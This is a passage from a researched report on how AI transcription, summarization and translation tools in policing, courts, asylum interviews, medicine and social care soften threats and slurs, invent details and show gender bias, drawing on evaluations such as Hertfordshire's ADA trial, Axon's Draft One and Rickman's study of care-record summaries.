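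The problem Meritt describes is plausible, and Calder and colleagues raise the same concern about English police work. Nobody appears to have published an independent count of how often this happens in either setting. The danger is greatest when a tool blocks only part of the material. For example, a tool given forty exhibits might block the two most abusive and produce a fluent summary of the other thirty-eight. Unless the tool reports the gap, a lawyer could prepare the case without knowing that the worst messages exist.

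### Abuse in translation

Abusive text can be harder to translate than to paraphrase in the same language, because the other language may lack an equally strong word. Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, studied this with Singlish, the informal English of Singapore, which mixes in words from Malay, Hokkien and other languages. They designed a system around GPT-4o-mini to preserve the original's offensiveness and used it to translate Singlish sentences into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. People rated how well 200 of the translations conveyed the original meaning and tone, from 1 to 5. They also rated 20 reference translations that human annotators had chosen or written.

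| Language | AI translations | Reference translations |
|---|---|---|
| Malay | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Chinese | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Tamil | 2.49 | 3.30 |

The Malay and Chinese translations were close to the references, but the Tamil ones were much worse. Annotators complained that the Tamil translations were often sanitized or emotionally flat even when the meaning was right, with insults softened or replaced by polite words. Only two people rated the Tamil, and Ge and colleagues found that they marked strictly. The Tamil references also scored poorly, partly because much Singlish slang has no direct equivalent in Tamil, so the model was not the only cause of the low scores.

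The study's volunteers also softened harmful content. They came from public-sector organizations and helped choose and write the reference translations. Their discomfort with the content made them apply stricter moral limits to their own translations, much like the police interpreters who tone down a suspect's swearing. If a developer scores a model against such translations, the model could do well by softening the text too.

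*Translate, then Detect*, by contrast, provides some evidence that translation preserves much of the abuse in a text. One of its methods for detecting abusive posts in many languages was to translate each post into English and run an English toxicity classifier on it. In 13 of 16 languages, the best system of this kind beat the best available classifier that worked on the original language and had not been trained on similar data. It could not have done so if translation had removed most of the abuse. But the English classifier only had to separate toxic posts from harmless ones, so it could still label "you stupid foreigner" as toxic after a much worse slur had disappeared.

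Developers of dedicated translation systems have paid more attention to the opposite error, in which the software inserts an insult that the speaker never used. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, tested for this in Meta's new translation models, which cover more than 1,600 languages. They used a classifier to score the toxicity of each original and its translation, adjusted for the classifier's tendency to score some languages higher than others, and subtracted:

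Added toxicity = toxicity score of the translation − toxicity score of the original

The test flagged a translation if the difference was above a set threshold and the classifier gave the translation more than a 20% chance of being toxic. Across 207 languages, it flagged fewer than 1.5% of every system's translations, including those from two older systems used for comparison. This is good evidence that such systems rarely add insults to harmless sentences.

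The test can't support Alastruey and colleagues' further conclusion that the systems reliably preserve the toxicity of the original. Professional writers had composed the sentences to be free of toxic language, so the translations had no toxicity to preserve. The test also flags only increases in toxicity, so a system that deleted every insult would get a perfect result. Suppose the classifier gave Lucía's Spanish sentence a score of 4 and the translation "If you call the police I'll kill you, you South American" a score of 1. The added toxicity would be −3, and the translation would pass.

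Applying the same subtraction to abusive sentences and flagging large drops could help researchers find softened translations. They would still need a classifier that can rate the strength of insults in both languages. If its training had not covered *sudaca*, for example, the score would not drop when a translation left the word out.

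## Police statements, court transcripts and asylum interviews

Most experiments on softening have used reviews, news articles or sentences from the web. The closest look at real testimony comes from Hertfordshire, just north of London, where people who report domestic abuse but don't need an urgent visit can talk to an officer by video call. The officer aims to have a signed witness statement by the end of the call. In a trial there, software called ADA (Anathem Digital Assistant) transcribed the call and drafted the statement, a risk assessment and a handover summary from the transcript. Drafting the statement took two or three minutes. The officer corrected it, and the witness then signed it electronically.

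Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, assessed ADA's first version for the Open University. An English witness statement should use the witness's own words, and any quotation of the offender should include swear words in full. ADA, a tool for domestic abuse cases, at first replaced swear words with asterisks, even though the offender's words may be the main evidence in these cases.

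The developers fixed the asterisks soon after officers reported them. They later traced some new errors to code they had rewritten for these early fixes. A police force using such a tool would therefore need to test it on swear words after every update, even if nobody has changed the profanity setting.

### Statements that read like academic prose

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird compared 14 statements drafted by ADA with eight written by officers. All came from test interviews or closed cases, because the force had paused the project. The sample was small, but some differences were statistically significant.

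Software that sorts writing by style labeled ADA's statements "academic prose" six times as often as the officers' statements, and never labeled one of ADA's "conversation". ADA's were also harder to read, although their sentences were shorter. The researchers used the Flesch score, on which plain English gets 60 to 70 and harder text gets less:

Flesch score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

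ADA scored 53 and the officers 63, although ADA averaged 18.7 words per sentence and the officers 26.8. Sentence length alone would have put ADA about eight points ahead, so by the formula, ADA must have used about one more syllable in every five words than the officers.

One officer found the word "insidious" in a draft and knew that nobody had said it during the interview. A word the witness never used could count against her in cross-examination, even if, like this one, it doesn't soften her account.

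ADA also used the passive voice more than the officers did. In the two cases for which Walley and Glasspoole-Bird published paired figures, 15% and 25% of ADA's sentences were passive, compared with 6% and 4% of the officers'. The passive can omit who did something, as in "my phone was taken" instead of "he took my phone".

### One assault in two versions

The most useful part of the evaluation is the extracts from two statements based on the same interview, one by ADA and one by an officer. The witness describes her partner, whom the researchers call John, putting his hands around her neck. She also describes the night before, when he took an overdose and she tried to call 999, the British emergency number.

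| Detail | ADA's draft | Officer's statement | Effect of ADA's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | "On a Sunday morning" | "On Sunday 18th February 2024" | Vaguer |
| What led to the assault | He was angry that she had locked her phone | She said she was leaving and refused him money | Milder |
| The assault | "attempting to strangle me" | "pinned me down by putting his hands around my neck" | Mostly harsher |
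| Why she didn't resist | She feared "more severe violence" | "I know when I try and resist he gets angrier" | Harsher, but loses a pattern |
| How it ended | He stopped "of his own accord" | He let go after a few seconds and "didn't squeeze" | Mixed |
| The 999 call | He took the phone and disconnected the call | "he knocked the phone out of my hand" | Less violent, more deliberate |

ADA's account of what led to the assault is the clearest case of softening. An officer assessing the risk to this woman would want to know that John became violent when she said she was leaving, and that he had been demanding money. ADA's version could be read as describing a quarrel about a phone. The extracts are short, and her plan to leave may appear elsewhere in ADA's version. Another paragraph does refer to John's "financial actions", but a reader would have to connect them to the assault.

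The assault reads as more serious in ADA's draft. "Strangle" is a stronger word than any in the officer's version, and the draft leaves out that John didn't squeeze and that it lasted a few seconds, both of which help him. But "attempting" suggests that he failed. England and Wales made non-fatal strangulation a separate offense in 2022, so a prosecutor would need to know what John did with his hands, and the officer's plain description is more useful for that than the name of a crime.

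ADA also made the sentence about resisting harsher, but weaker as evidence. "I know when I try and resist he gets angrier" implies that this has happened before. ADA turned it into a fear about what might happen on this occasion, so a reader would have no reason to ask about earlier incidents.

The phrase "of his own accord" gives John some credit for stopping, and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird thought it was out of place. They estimated that about half of ADA's text in these extracts might need reworking.

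The officer's version isn't verbatim either, because officers also rephrase what witnesses tell them, sometimes badly. The evaluation doesn't include the recording or its transcript, so an outsider can't tell whether John knocked the phone out of her hand or took it and ended the call. The comparison shows how much two accounts of one interview can differ, but it can't establish that ADA caused all of the differences.

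The extracts also contain no swearing, so the evaluation gives no example of how ADA handled an offender's insults once the asterisks were gone.

### Details that nobody gave

Officers kept a log of ADA's errors. Some were easy to catch, such as the name of an Indian politician, Akhilesh Yadav, appearing in a transcript for no apparent reason. Others were harder to spot because they would fit into almost any statement. One draft described a man as having "a known history of violence" and added that "he has never been violent towards me", though the witness had said neither. The first phrase could make the police treat him as more dangerous than the evidence justified, and the second could destroy the case if the witness later described an assault.

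ADA also added a time, about 18:00, to a threat to "jump" someone. If the suspect could prove he was at work then, the false time might cause a true allegation to be rejected.

In another draft, ADA invented clear weather and an unobstructed view for a witness who had seen two people outside a house. English courts ask about visibility and obstructions when a case depends on identification, so the model may have been adding what a good statement usually contains. That is only a guess, but it would explain why such inventions are hard to spot, since a careful officer would record the same kinds of details.

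Hallucinations became less common as the trial went on, though Walley and Glasspoole-Bird give no rate. They thought the biggest risk was subtle errors, which an officer might miss under time pressure. One officer was more confident, reasoning that a misrepresentation should never remain in a statement because the officer and the witness both read it. Colleagues who didn't use the tool worried that people would stop checking properly once they trusted it.

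Checking the draft may also have become harder. One officer who normally took three or four pages of notes took less than one with ADA running. Officers said this let them look at the witness and think about their questions, which helps someone describing abuse. An officer with dyslexia found it especially helpful. But an officer with hardly any notes has little to compare the draft with, and must rely on memory or replay the call.

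The software worked only from sound, so it missed bruises and tears unless somebody mentioned them. Some officers began describing injuries aloud: "I can see you've got a bruise." They could also type a note about the witness's distress into the draft. If they forgot, the statement would not show that she had been crying.

### Three more documents for every case

Calls and paperwork took longer with ADA in this trial. When a call led to a criminal investigation, the call took six minutes longer and the paperwork 48 minutes longer. For calls that didn't involve a crime, the increases were two minutes and 12 minutes. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird put the average at 18.5 extra minutes per incident, or 43 to 67 minutes per shift. These figures are rough because officers used the tool on few calls and were still learning it.

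They also don't cover all the work that follows. If a case goes to court, prosecutors and the defense need to be able to see how the officer changed the transcript and the statement. The researchers expected each case to produce at least three more documents. The officer must tell the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) about these, then redact and supply them on request.

Keeping the software's drafts is a burden, but they would show whether the officer corrected its version or accepted it. The drafts can also mislead. Suppose the software writes "he warned me" and the officer, who remembers the call, changes it to "he said he'd kill me". The defense could argue that the officer made the threat sound worse. Settling which version is right requires the recording, because the drafts don't establish what was said.

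Walley and Glasspoole-Bird concluded that the first version hadn't proved its value but that the force should continue with the second, which was ready for testing in March 2025. Officers had asked for a screen for checking the people, places and times before the software wrote anything. That check would catch the invented 18:00 but would be less useful for catching a milder verb.

### How a softened statement could change the charge

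Calder and colleagues use the ADA evaluation, among other sources, to trace how such errors could later affect a case. Most of their 42 examples are hypothetical.

In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service decides whether to charge people with serious offenses. It first asks whether there is enough reliable and admissible evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and then whether a prosecution is in the public interest, which depends partly on how serious the crime was. A softened statement could cause a case to fail either test, because it may omit the words that establish the offense or phrase them so mildly that the incident seems too trivial to prosecute.

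A case can also go ahead on too minor a charge. If Lucía lived in England and her statement said only that her neighbor was "verbally aggressive", a prosecutor might consider only a low-level public order offense rather than a threat to kill. The neighbor's conviction for the lesser offense would then look like a successful outcome.

Calder and colleagues point out that an officer's exact words can matter too. When someone is on trial for resisting arrest, the court may need to know what the officer said during the arrest. A tool that removes swearing would remove the officer's as well as the suspect's, much as the English clerk did by hand in the affray interview.

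Calder and colleagues also expect uniform style to cause problems. Officers who attend the same incident already write similar statements, and a language model could make them nearly identical. A defense lawyer could then suggest that the officers had agreed on a story when they had only used the same software. If the tool also toned down a victim's emotional language, her statement might not match the way she speaks in court, and the defense could use the mismatch against her. In a footnote, Calder and colleagues admit that they have "in effect produced a crib sheet for defence lawyers".

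A real case from 2025 shows that an AI error can reach an important police decision. The authorities banned fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match, relying partly on police intelligence that turned out to be inaccurate. The chief constable of West Midlands Police later told Parliament that Microsoft Copilot had produced an erroneous result about a match against West Ham. The case did not involve testimony, but the error got past people whose job was to check intelligence.

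Most practically, they suggest that developers ask why a tool can't present the relevant information in its raw form. For a threat, that would mean quoting the transcript and linking to the recording, without adding any sentences of the tool's own.

### Police reports from body cameras

American police have produced AI-drafted reports on a much larger scale. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 reports written with Axon's Draft One between December 2024 and March 2025, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

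An officer using Draft One selects a body-camera video, and the software transcribes the audio but does not analyze the images. A language model then turns the transcript into a first-person narrative in the officer's voice (Stanley, 2024, *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*). The draft contains bracketed gaps for details the officer should add. After editing the draft, the officer signs an acknowledgment that the report began as an AI draft and copies the text into the department's records system.

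The witness narrates an ADA statement, but the officer narrates a Draft One report, so Lucía's sentence would normally appear there as something she told the police. The report could naturally include "She stated that her neighbor had threatened her," and nothing about the format would prompt the officer to ask for the exact words.

An Axon executive told prosecutors that the company had turned off "all the creativity" so that the model "sticks to the facts". This probably refers to a setting that makes the model's choice of words less random. That may reduce invented details, but it wouldn't stop the model from softening threats, because the most predictable way to report a threat may well be a bland one. Axon also gives the model instructions about what a good police report looks like. Stanley argues that the public should be able to read these instructions, because small changes in their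 wording can change the output a lot. An instruction to keep a professional tone, for example, could soften the threats in every report.

Departments can have Axon's software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check that officers are reading the draft. The company's chief executive said most agencies didn't want this feature. It would be a weak check for softened language, because an officer who notices an absurd sentence can still miss that "I'll kill you" has become "he was upset".

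Axon's original default settings excluded incidents involving felonies or arrests. Its executives said in 2024 that agencies were rapidly removing this restriction and that most agencies with the product used it for everything. Departments had therefore extended the tool from minor incidents to serious ones before there was much evidence about its use in either.

Adams and colleagues (2024) ran the first randomized trial of Draft One, in one American police department, and found that officers who used it didn't write reports any faster. Some departments have since reported time savings and others haven't. The only evidence on quality that Adams and colleagues could cite was an internal study by Axon, which sells Draft One. It found better terminology and coherence, and about the same completeness, neutrality and objectivity. An independent study would carry more weight. A general rating for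 completeness could also miss the loss of a single sentence, even one that describes the crime.

### What the audit logs don't contain

Measuring softening in Draft One would mean comparing its first drafts with the recordings and the finished reports. In 2025, EFF investigated using Axon's manuals and public records from police departments, and found that Draft One deleted each draft when the officer closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgment, but not which words came from the software.

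Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list the reports written with Draft One. Palm Beach could list them only because its reports contained a disclosure with the product's name, which staff could search for. Axon tracked which reports used Draft One, and exported the list for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

Axon's senior product manager for generative AI had already said in a webinar for prosecutors that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon director compared the tool to a word processor, saying nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF asked the company for further clarification but had received no reply when it published its findings.

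The word processor comparison is partly fair, because officers have always revised their reports and courts haven't asked for every deleted sentence. But an ordinary word processor doesn't supply the first account of what a witness said. The workload argument is stronger, because Hertfordshire found that keeping the drafts creates work. But if a draft disagrees with the final report, deleting it prevents anyone from examining the disagreement. California has since passed a law requiring police to keep the first draft, so EFF's description may no longer fit the product everywhere.

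EFF also found that a software bug had at least three times let officers skip the safeguards against submitting an unread draft. EFF learned of this only because Axon had told a police department. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any police narratives written with AI, but said it hoped such reports would become reliable enough in future.

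In August 2026 Stanley also worried that the companies drafting reports sell equipment that appears in them. Axon, for example, makes Tasers and might prefer a report that plays down a Taser's effect on someone. A company that is now part of Motorola Solutions, which sells an AI report writer, once recommended that police leave its license plate readers out of their reports where possible. Stanley doubts that any company is using AI to slant reports this way yet, and there is no evidence that one is. But outsiders would find it difficult to check without the first drafts or the model's instructions.

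### AI transcripts in court

Courts have been more cautious, and most of their projects are still pilots. In England and Wales, contractors produce Crown Court transcripts. In April 2026, the Ministry of Justice announced a study of whether its own tool, Justice Transcribe, could meet the required accuracy standard faster and at lower cost. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* (October 2026) presents probation officers' use of the tool as a lesson in raising public sector productivity.

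Judges are also trying it in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, the tribunal that hears appeals against asylum decisions. The ministry's Justice AI Unit says early results include less note-taking, faster documents and more time for the people at the hearing. These could improve hearings, but none of them measures accuracy. A judge who stops taking notes also loses a separate record to check the transcript against, as the officers in Hertfordshire did.

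The legal status of these transcripts matters as much as their error rate. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether they would have the same standing as human ones in appeals and judicial reviews. The courts minister, Sackman (2026), replied in *Criminal Proceedings* by describing pilots in which the software assists judges. Solicitor News' *AI-Generated Transcripts Piloted in Criminal Proceedings as Government Acknowledges Error Risks* reports that the government has also accepted that it will need safeguards for finding and correcting errors. Katie Wheatley, a partner at the law firm Bindmans, told the New Law Journal that faster and cheaper transcripts would help everyone involved in a case if they were accurate, and that the research should examine how to verify their accuracy.

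Speech recognition can be improved for courts, but the improvement may not extend to the words that matter in a threats case. Researchers at the University of Surrey trained a system on 139 hours of UK Supreme Court hearings and legal documents, and it made up to 9% fewer errors than leading commercial tools. It was particularly good at case names, legal provisions and judges' titles. The Supreme Court hears arguments from lawyers and almost never hears witnesses, so the training data would probably include very little crying, shouting or swearing. A trial court would need to test the system on recordings of testimony.

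Some barristers are using transcripts as working aids. In September 2026 a Crown Court judge let six of them record proceedings instead of taking notes by hand, and called the decision "something of a leap into uncharted territory" (Rose, 2026, *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings*). A barrister who spots an odd sentence in such a transcript can check it against the audio before relying on it.

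In the United States, a shortage of court reporters is making recordings more important. California's Supreme Court ruled in August 2026 that courts should record hearings when no certified reporter is available, a defeat for the reporters' unions (Sabalow, 2026, *No court reporter?*). The ruling isn't about AI, but software could transcribe the new recordings, and a person could check the transcripts against the audio, as Judge Berg did in *Smith*. For a poor litigant who would otherwise have had no record, even a flawed transcript is a clear improvement if the audio is kept with it.

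*State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026), an October article in the Williamsburg Independent, covers a study by a national research center for state courts. The study also treats AI-assisted transcription as a promising way to make transcripts more available, but it identifies risks. A Senate bill from March 2026, the *Research and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence AI in Courts Act of 2026*, would set up a task force to assess the accuracy of speech recognition in the justice system and its effects on privacy and civil liberties.

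### Summaries of asylum interviews

In an asylum interview, the applicant's own account may be nearly all the evidence, because applicants often have no documents or witnesses. Many speak through an interpreter, so their words have already changed once before software summarizes them.

The UK Home Office has piloted a language model that summarizes asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide claims. Its own evaluation, published in 2025, found that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, but that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot.

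The 9% figure combines inaccurate summaries with summaries that lack references, which may be accurate but are harder to check. It may also miss some summaries that soften the testimony, since a summary with all its references could still describe a death threat as "hostility". In ordinary use, an official would have to notice a bad summary before anyone could remove it, but the summaries save time largely because officials don't read the full transcript.

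Softening could affect the outcome of an asylum claim because a refugee must have a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as race, religion, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Suppose a gay man says that his neighbors called him a homophobic slur and threatened to burn down his house while he slept. The threat shows how serious the danger is, and the slur shows the reason for it. If a summary reduces this to "experienced hostility from neighbors", the official loses the evidence on both points.

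Added details can be just as harmful. Officials and judges often test an applicant's honesty by looking for differences between accounts. If the summary dates the threat to March, which the man never said, and he tells the tribunal it happened in May, he may appear to be lying.

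## Medical notes and social care records

Doctors and social workers write notes mainly to decide how to help someone, but a court or another agency may read the same notes years later as evidence of abuse. AI scribes are already widely available to these professionals. According to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 98% of GPs, Britain's family doctors, have access to AI transcription through a single platform, Accurx, though they may not all use it.

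### How to write down what a patient says

*Documenting Domestic Violence* (Isaac and Enos, 2001), a guide for the US Justice Department's research agency, tells clinicians to put a patient's own words in quotation marks or introduce them with "patient states" or "patient reports". "Patient was kicked in abdomen" doesn't show who said so, while "patient claims" and "patient alleges" suggest that the clinician doubts the patient. If a clinician's observations conflict with the patient's account, the guide says the clinician should record the reason for the difference.

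The guide also warns against legal terms such as "assault", "assailant" and "alleged perpetrator". It advises clinicians to identify the attacker by quoting the patient, for example by writing "The patient stated, 'My boyfriend kicked and punched me.'" Courts may refuse to admit a conclusion such as "patient is a battered woman" if the note doesn't give the facts behind it. An AI scribe could therefore weaken a note by making the language stronger, much as the Hertfordshire software did when it wrote "strangle".

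Patients can use these notes to seek a restraining order, or to support a claim for housing, victim compensation or immigration relief. A police report is often the only other evidence from outside the relationship.

At trial, a medical note must first satisfy the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside court. One exception covers statements about diagnosis and treatment. Another covers excited utterances, for which the note must show that the patient was still reacting to the event. Isaac and Enos therefore ask clinicians to record how the patient was behaving and how long ago the abuse happened. They valued the excited utterance exception because it could allow a prosecution even if the patient was unwilling to testify. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the US Supreme Court restricted the use of statements from people who don't testify, though the restriction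 is less likely to affect what patients say to get treatment.

Clinicians often fell short of this standard long before AI scribes. Isaac and Enos studied 184 visits with possible signs of abuse, drawn from the charts of 86 women in the Boston area. Only 28 of more than 800 statements in the records (3.4%) met all three of their criteria for an excited utterance. Statements most often fell short because the note didn't describe the patient's demeanor. The records contained one photograph for 93 injuries, and key passages were illegible in a third of the visits, a problem that typed notes solve. In *An Intervention to Improve Documentation of Intimate Partner Violence in Medical Records*, Enos later used survivors' accounts of their health care to design better training for clinicians.

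### From consultation to clinical note

An AI scribe gives a language model the transcript of a consultation and a template. The model sorts the conversation under the template's headings, and the clinician edits and signs the draft. A common template has four headings: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician finds), assessment (the diagnosis) and plan. Only the subjective section has an obvious place for a quotation, and clinicians mostly use that section for symptoms.

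This format suits most consultations. A doctor treating a sore knee doesn't need a word-for-word account of the staircase. But suppose Lucía goes to a clinic on the afternoon of the threat because her heart is racing, and tells the doctor in English what her neighbor said. Here are two invented notes of that visit:

| Heading | Ordinary short note | Note with her words and demeanor |
|---|---|---|
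| Subjective | Palpitations since this morning after conflict with neighbor. | Palpitations since 9 a.m. Patient states that her neighbor then told her, "If you call the police I'll kill you, you fucking *sudaca*." |
| Objective | Pulse 112. Anxious. | Pulse 112 at 2 p.m. Crying and shaking. |
| Assessment | Acute stress reaction. | Acute stress reaction. |
| Plan | Return in one week. | Discussed whether she is safe at home. Return in one week. |

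The diagnosis is the same in both notes, but only the second would be much use to a prosecutor. "Conflict with neighbor" in the first could even suggest that Lucía had started a quarrel. A court might decide that five hours is too long for an excited utterance, but the second note at least gives the times and describes her condition. If Lucía had spoken through an interpreter, the interpreter would have had to pass on the slur, and the scribe could still have left it out.

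Isaac and Enos also tell clinicians not to put "domestic violence" in the diagnosis section, because it isn't a medical term and a court has to decide whether it occurred. The advice is reasonable, but it means the diagnosis in a well-written note may contain no hint of abuse. If another AI tool later condenses ten years of notes into a list of diagnoses, the list will leave out the patient's account.

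Demeanor may be even harder for a scribe to capture than a quotation. If the scribe works only from sound, as the Hertfordshire software did, the doctor has to add any mention of tears or bruises to a draft that already looks finished.

The exact words also matter when a clinician assesses danger. "Sometimes I wish I wouldn't wake up" and "I've been saving up my pills" could both become "patient reports suicidal thoughts", but the second patient has described a method and begun preparing. The same is true of threats to others. A man who says he could kill his brother may only be venting. If he adds that he knows what time his brother gets home, his doctor should take the threat much more seriously, but a summary might record only "anger toward family member".

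### Identical records for men and women

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether models summarize the same needs differently for men and women. The study used real records from a London local authority, in which social workers had described older people's needs. Rickman had Meta's Llama 3 make a copy of each record with the gender swapped, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". A program then checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman". Rickman discarded pairs that didn't match, leaving 617, of which 361 were originally about women and 256 about men.

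The test follows a definition called counterfactual fairness. A model treats someone fairly if changing that person's gender, and nothing else, would leave the probability of every possible output the same:

P(output = y with gender a) = P(output = y with gender a′)

Here *a* is the person's actual gender, *a′* is the other gender in the comparison, and *y* is any output the model could produce. Everything else about the person stays fixed. Models rarely write the same summary twice, so Rickman compared tone and word counts across many summaries instead of looking for identical texts.

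Four models summarized both versions of every record at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024, while the other two, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks. These are the counts for the two newer models:

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
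| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

All three of Gemma's differences were statistically significant, and none of Llama 3's were. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. The physical health gap amounts to one extra word in every five or six summaries, so a social worker reading a single summary probably wouldn't notice it.

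In some pairs, though, the difference was large. Rickman gives these examples from Gemma's summaries:

| Summary of the man's record | Summary of the woman's record |
|---|---|
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | "current situation and her healthcare needs" |
| "unable to access the community" | "able to manage her daily activities" |

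A manager deciding whose assessment is more urgent could easily put the man first, even though the two people have the same needs and local authorities allocate care according to need. Rickman expects an in-person assessment to correct some of the false impression, but thinks it optimistic to assume it would correct all of it.

Gemma also used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often in the phrase "complex medical history". It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. This last gap is weaker evidence than the counts suggest, because Gemma summarized each record six times and the 18 uses may come from a few people.

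Gemma's summaries of women also tended to begin by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs," while its summaries of men began with the man. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in the women's summaries and 2,726 times in the men's. When length is tightly limited, such an opening leaves less room for the woman's illnesses, which might explain some of the omissions.

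The gap arose mostly because Gemma left real conditions out of the women's summaries, rather than inventing illnesses for the men. Rickman checked all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 cases where a term was in the summary but not in the original record, or at most one summary in about 1,600. The search covered diagnoses, so it doesn't measure how often models invent threats or suicidal thoughts.

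Rickman got similar results with about 400 synthetic records, so Gemma's pattern is probably not specific to one borough's records. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that 15 of 16 studies of gender bias had confirmed it. But a model can summarize these records without a measurable gap, as Llama 3 did. Llama 3 may not do so with other text, since Rickman cites research that found gender bias when it worked from Wikipedia content. These models are more than two years old, so a council can't use the results to choose between current products.

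Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence, because swapping the genders would not have produced a comparable situation. The study is good evidence that a model can describe women's illnesses in milder terms than men's, but it didn't test accounts of abuse. A model that reduces three named illnesses to "health complications" could plausibly reduce a beating to "relationship difficulties", though the study doesn't show whether this happens at the same rate, or more often for women.

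### What social workers say about the tools

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization that studies how AI affects society, looked at AI transcription in social work in 17 English and Scottish local authorities. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, between spring and autumn 2025, and CASCAIDr (2026) notes that they were interested in how the tools change responsibility and risk as well as workload. Local authorities had adopted the tools quickly. One product was in use in 85 of them in 2025, according to the institute's Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*

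Some of the errors concerned risk. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker whose tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had never mentioned it. The worker caught the error before it reached the case note, but CARE reports that such false warnings have appeared in official records. A false warning might make colleagues doubt whether a mother can look after her children, or whether she is reliable when she reports abuse.

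Other workers complained of "gibberish", and one had seen wrong names and a conversation about somebody's cat in children's files. Several found the writing "very academic and very formal". The statements ADA drafted for Hertfordshire police had the same fault, so it looks more like a common problem with language models than a flaw in one product. But interviews can't show how often these problems occur, and the people who agreed to take part may not be typical.

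The same social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic about the tools. Parker says social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support, largely because of paperwork. One interviewee said AI had halved their workload. Another, who had often worked until the early hours, no longer switched on a laptop at weekends.

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, made the case for AI transcription tools in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a CELCIS webinar in February 2026. Staff in children's services there had been working an average of nine unpaid hours a week and spending a third of their time on administration. In a pilot with the council's adult protection team, a tool called Magic Notes saved up to nine hours a week. Morgan and the institute's researcher, Oliver Bruff,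 both said that workers felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes. One social worker used the time she saved to message children and ask about their day at school. Children may be more willing to tell someone like that about abuse that might otherwise never be recorded.

Morgan describes the tool as "a Dictaphone and a typist". This fits the transcription, but Magic Notes also lists actions from a meeting, and a typist doesn't decide which parts of a conversation require action. The council requires staff to edit every note, and has managers check that the records are personal and don't look as if AI wrote them. The managers' check should catch stilted phrasing, but a manager who wasn't at the meeting is unlikely to notice that a threat is missing.

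Checking also takes time. Some social workers told the institute that they spent a few minutes checking, while others spent hours. Parker argues that employers should protect this time instead of treating it all as a saving, and warns that persistent gender bias is harder to spot than a plain error. One manager had wanted to test whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. If the second visit takes up the time for checking, the first family's notes may be less accurate. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute called current approaches to evaluation and ethics "limited and light-touch".

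The government has emphasized speed too. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) announced the first guidance on AI for both children's and adults' social care in England. It gives no accuracy figure, but cites a pilot in Swindon that cut administrative time by 63% and the time needed to write up an assessment from four hours to an hour and a half. The assessment conversation also fell from 90 minutes to 30. Some of the hour saved was probably typing, but a person who is afraid of a relative may need a long conversation before mentioning that fear.

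The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) says its guidance is non-statutory. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), which advises care providers, says a member of staff must review any AI-written care plan for accuracy.

Parker suggests that AI transcription, used responsibly, could be at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes. This is plausible, since the Israeli investigators left out a quarter of the relevant details that children gave them, and a social worker who writes up a visit days later may remember less. But local authorities have no detailed comparisons of the tools' accuracy or bias, so they can't tell which, if any, meet that standard.

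Errors in a care record can also affect decisions about other people. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service decides who is barred from working with children and vulnerable adults, often after an employer reports a worker. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) reports, citing a government transparency record, that the service's caseworkers now receive an AI summary with each referral. The system handles 1,200 cases a month, and Illingworth found no published accuracy figure. If a care worker threatened to hit a resident and an AI-drafted note called this "inappropriate communication", even a referral summary that was faithful to the documents would be based on the milder description.

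### Insults by clinicians and insults by abusers

Some rewording improves a note. "Hysterical woman claims boyfriend hit her" contains an insult, and "claims" implies doubt. "Patient was crying and stated that her boyfriend hit her" removes both and still records her distress. An AI scribe that makes this change follows Isaac and Enos's advice. They found negative comments about a patient's appearance, manner or motive in fewer than 1% of the Boston visits, but a single such comment can influence every clinician who later reads the chart.

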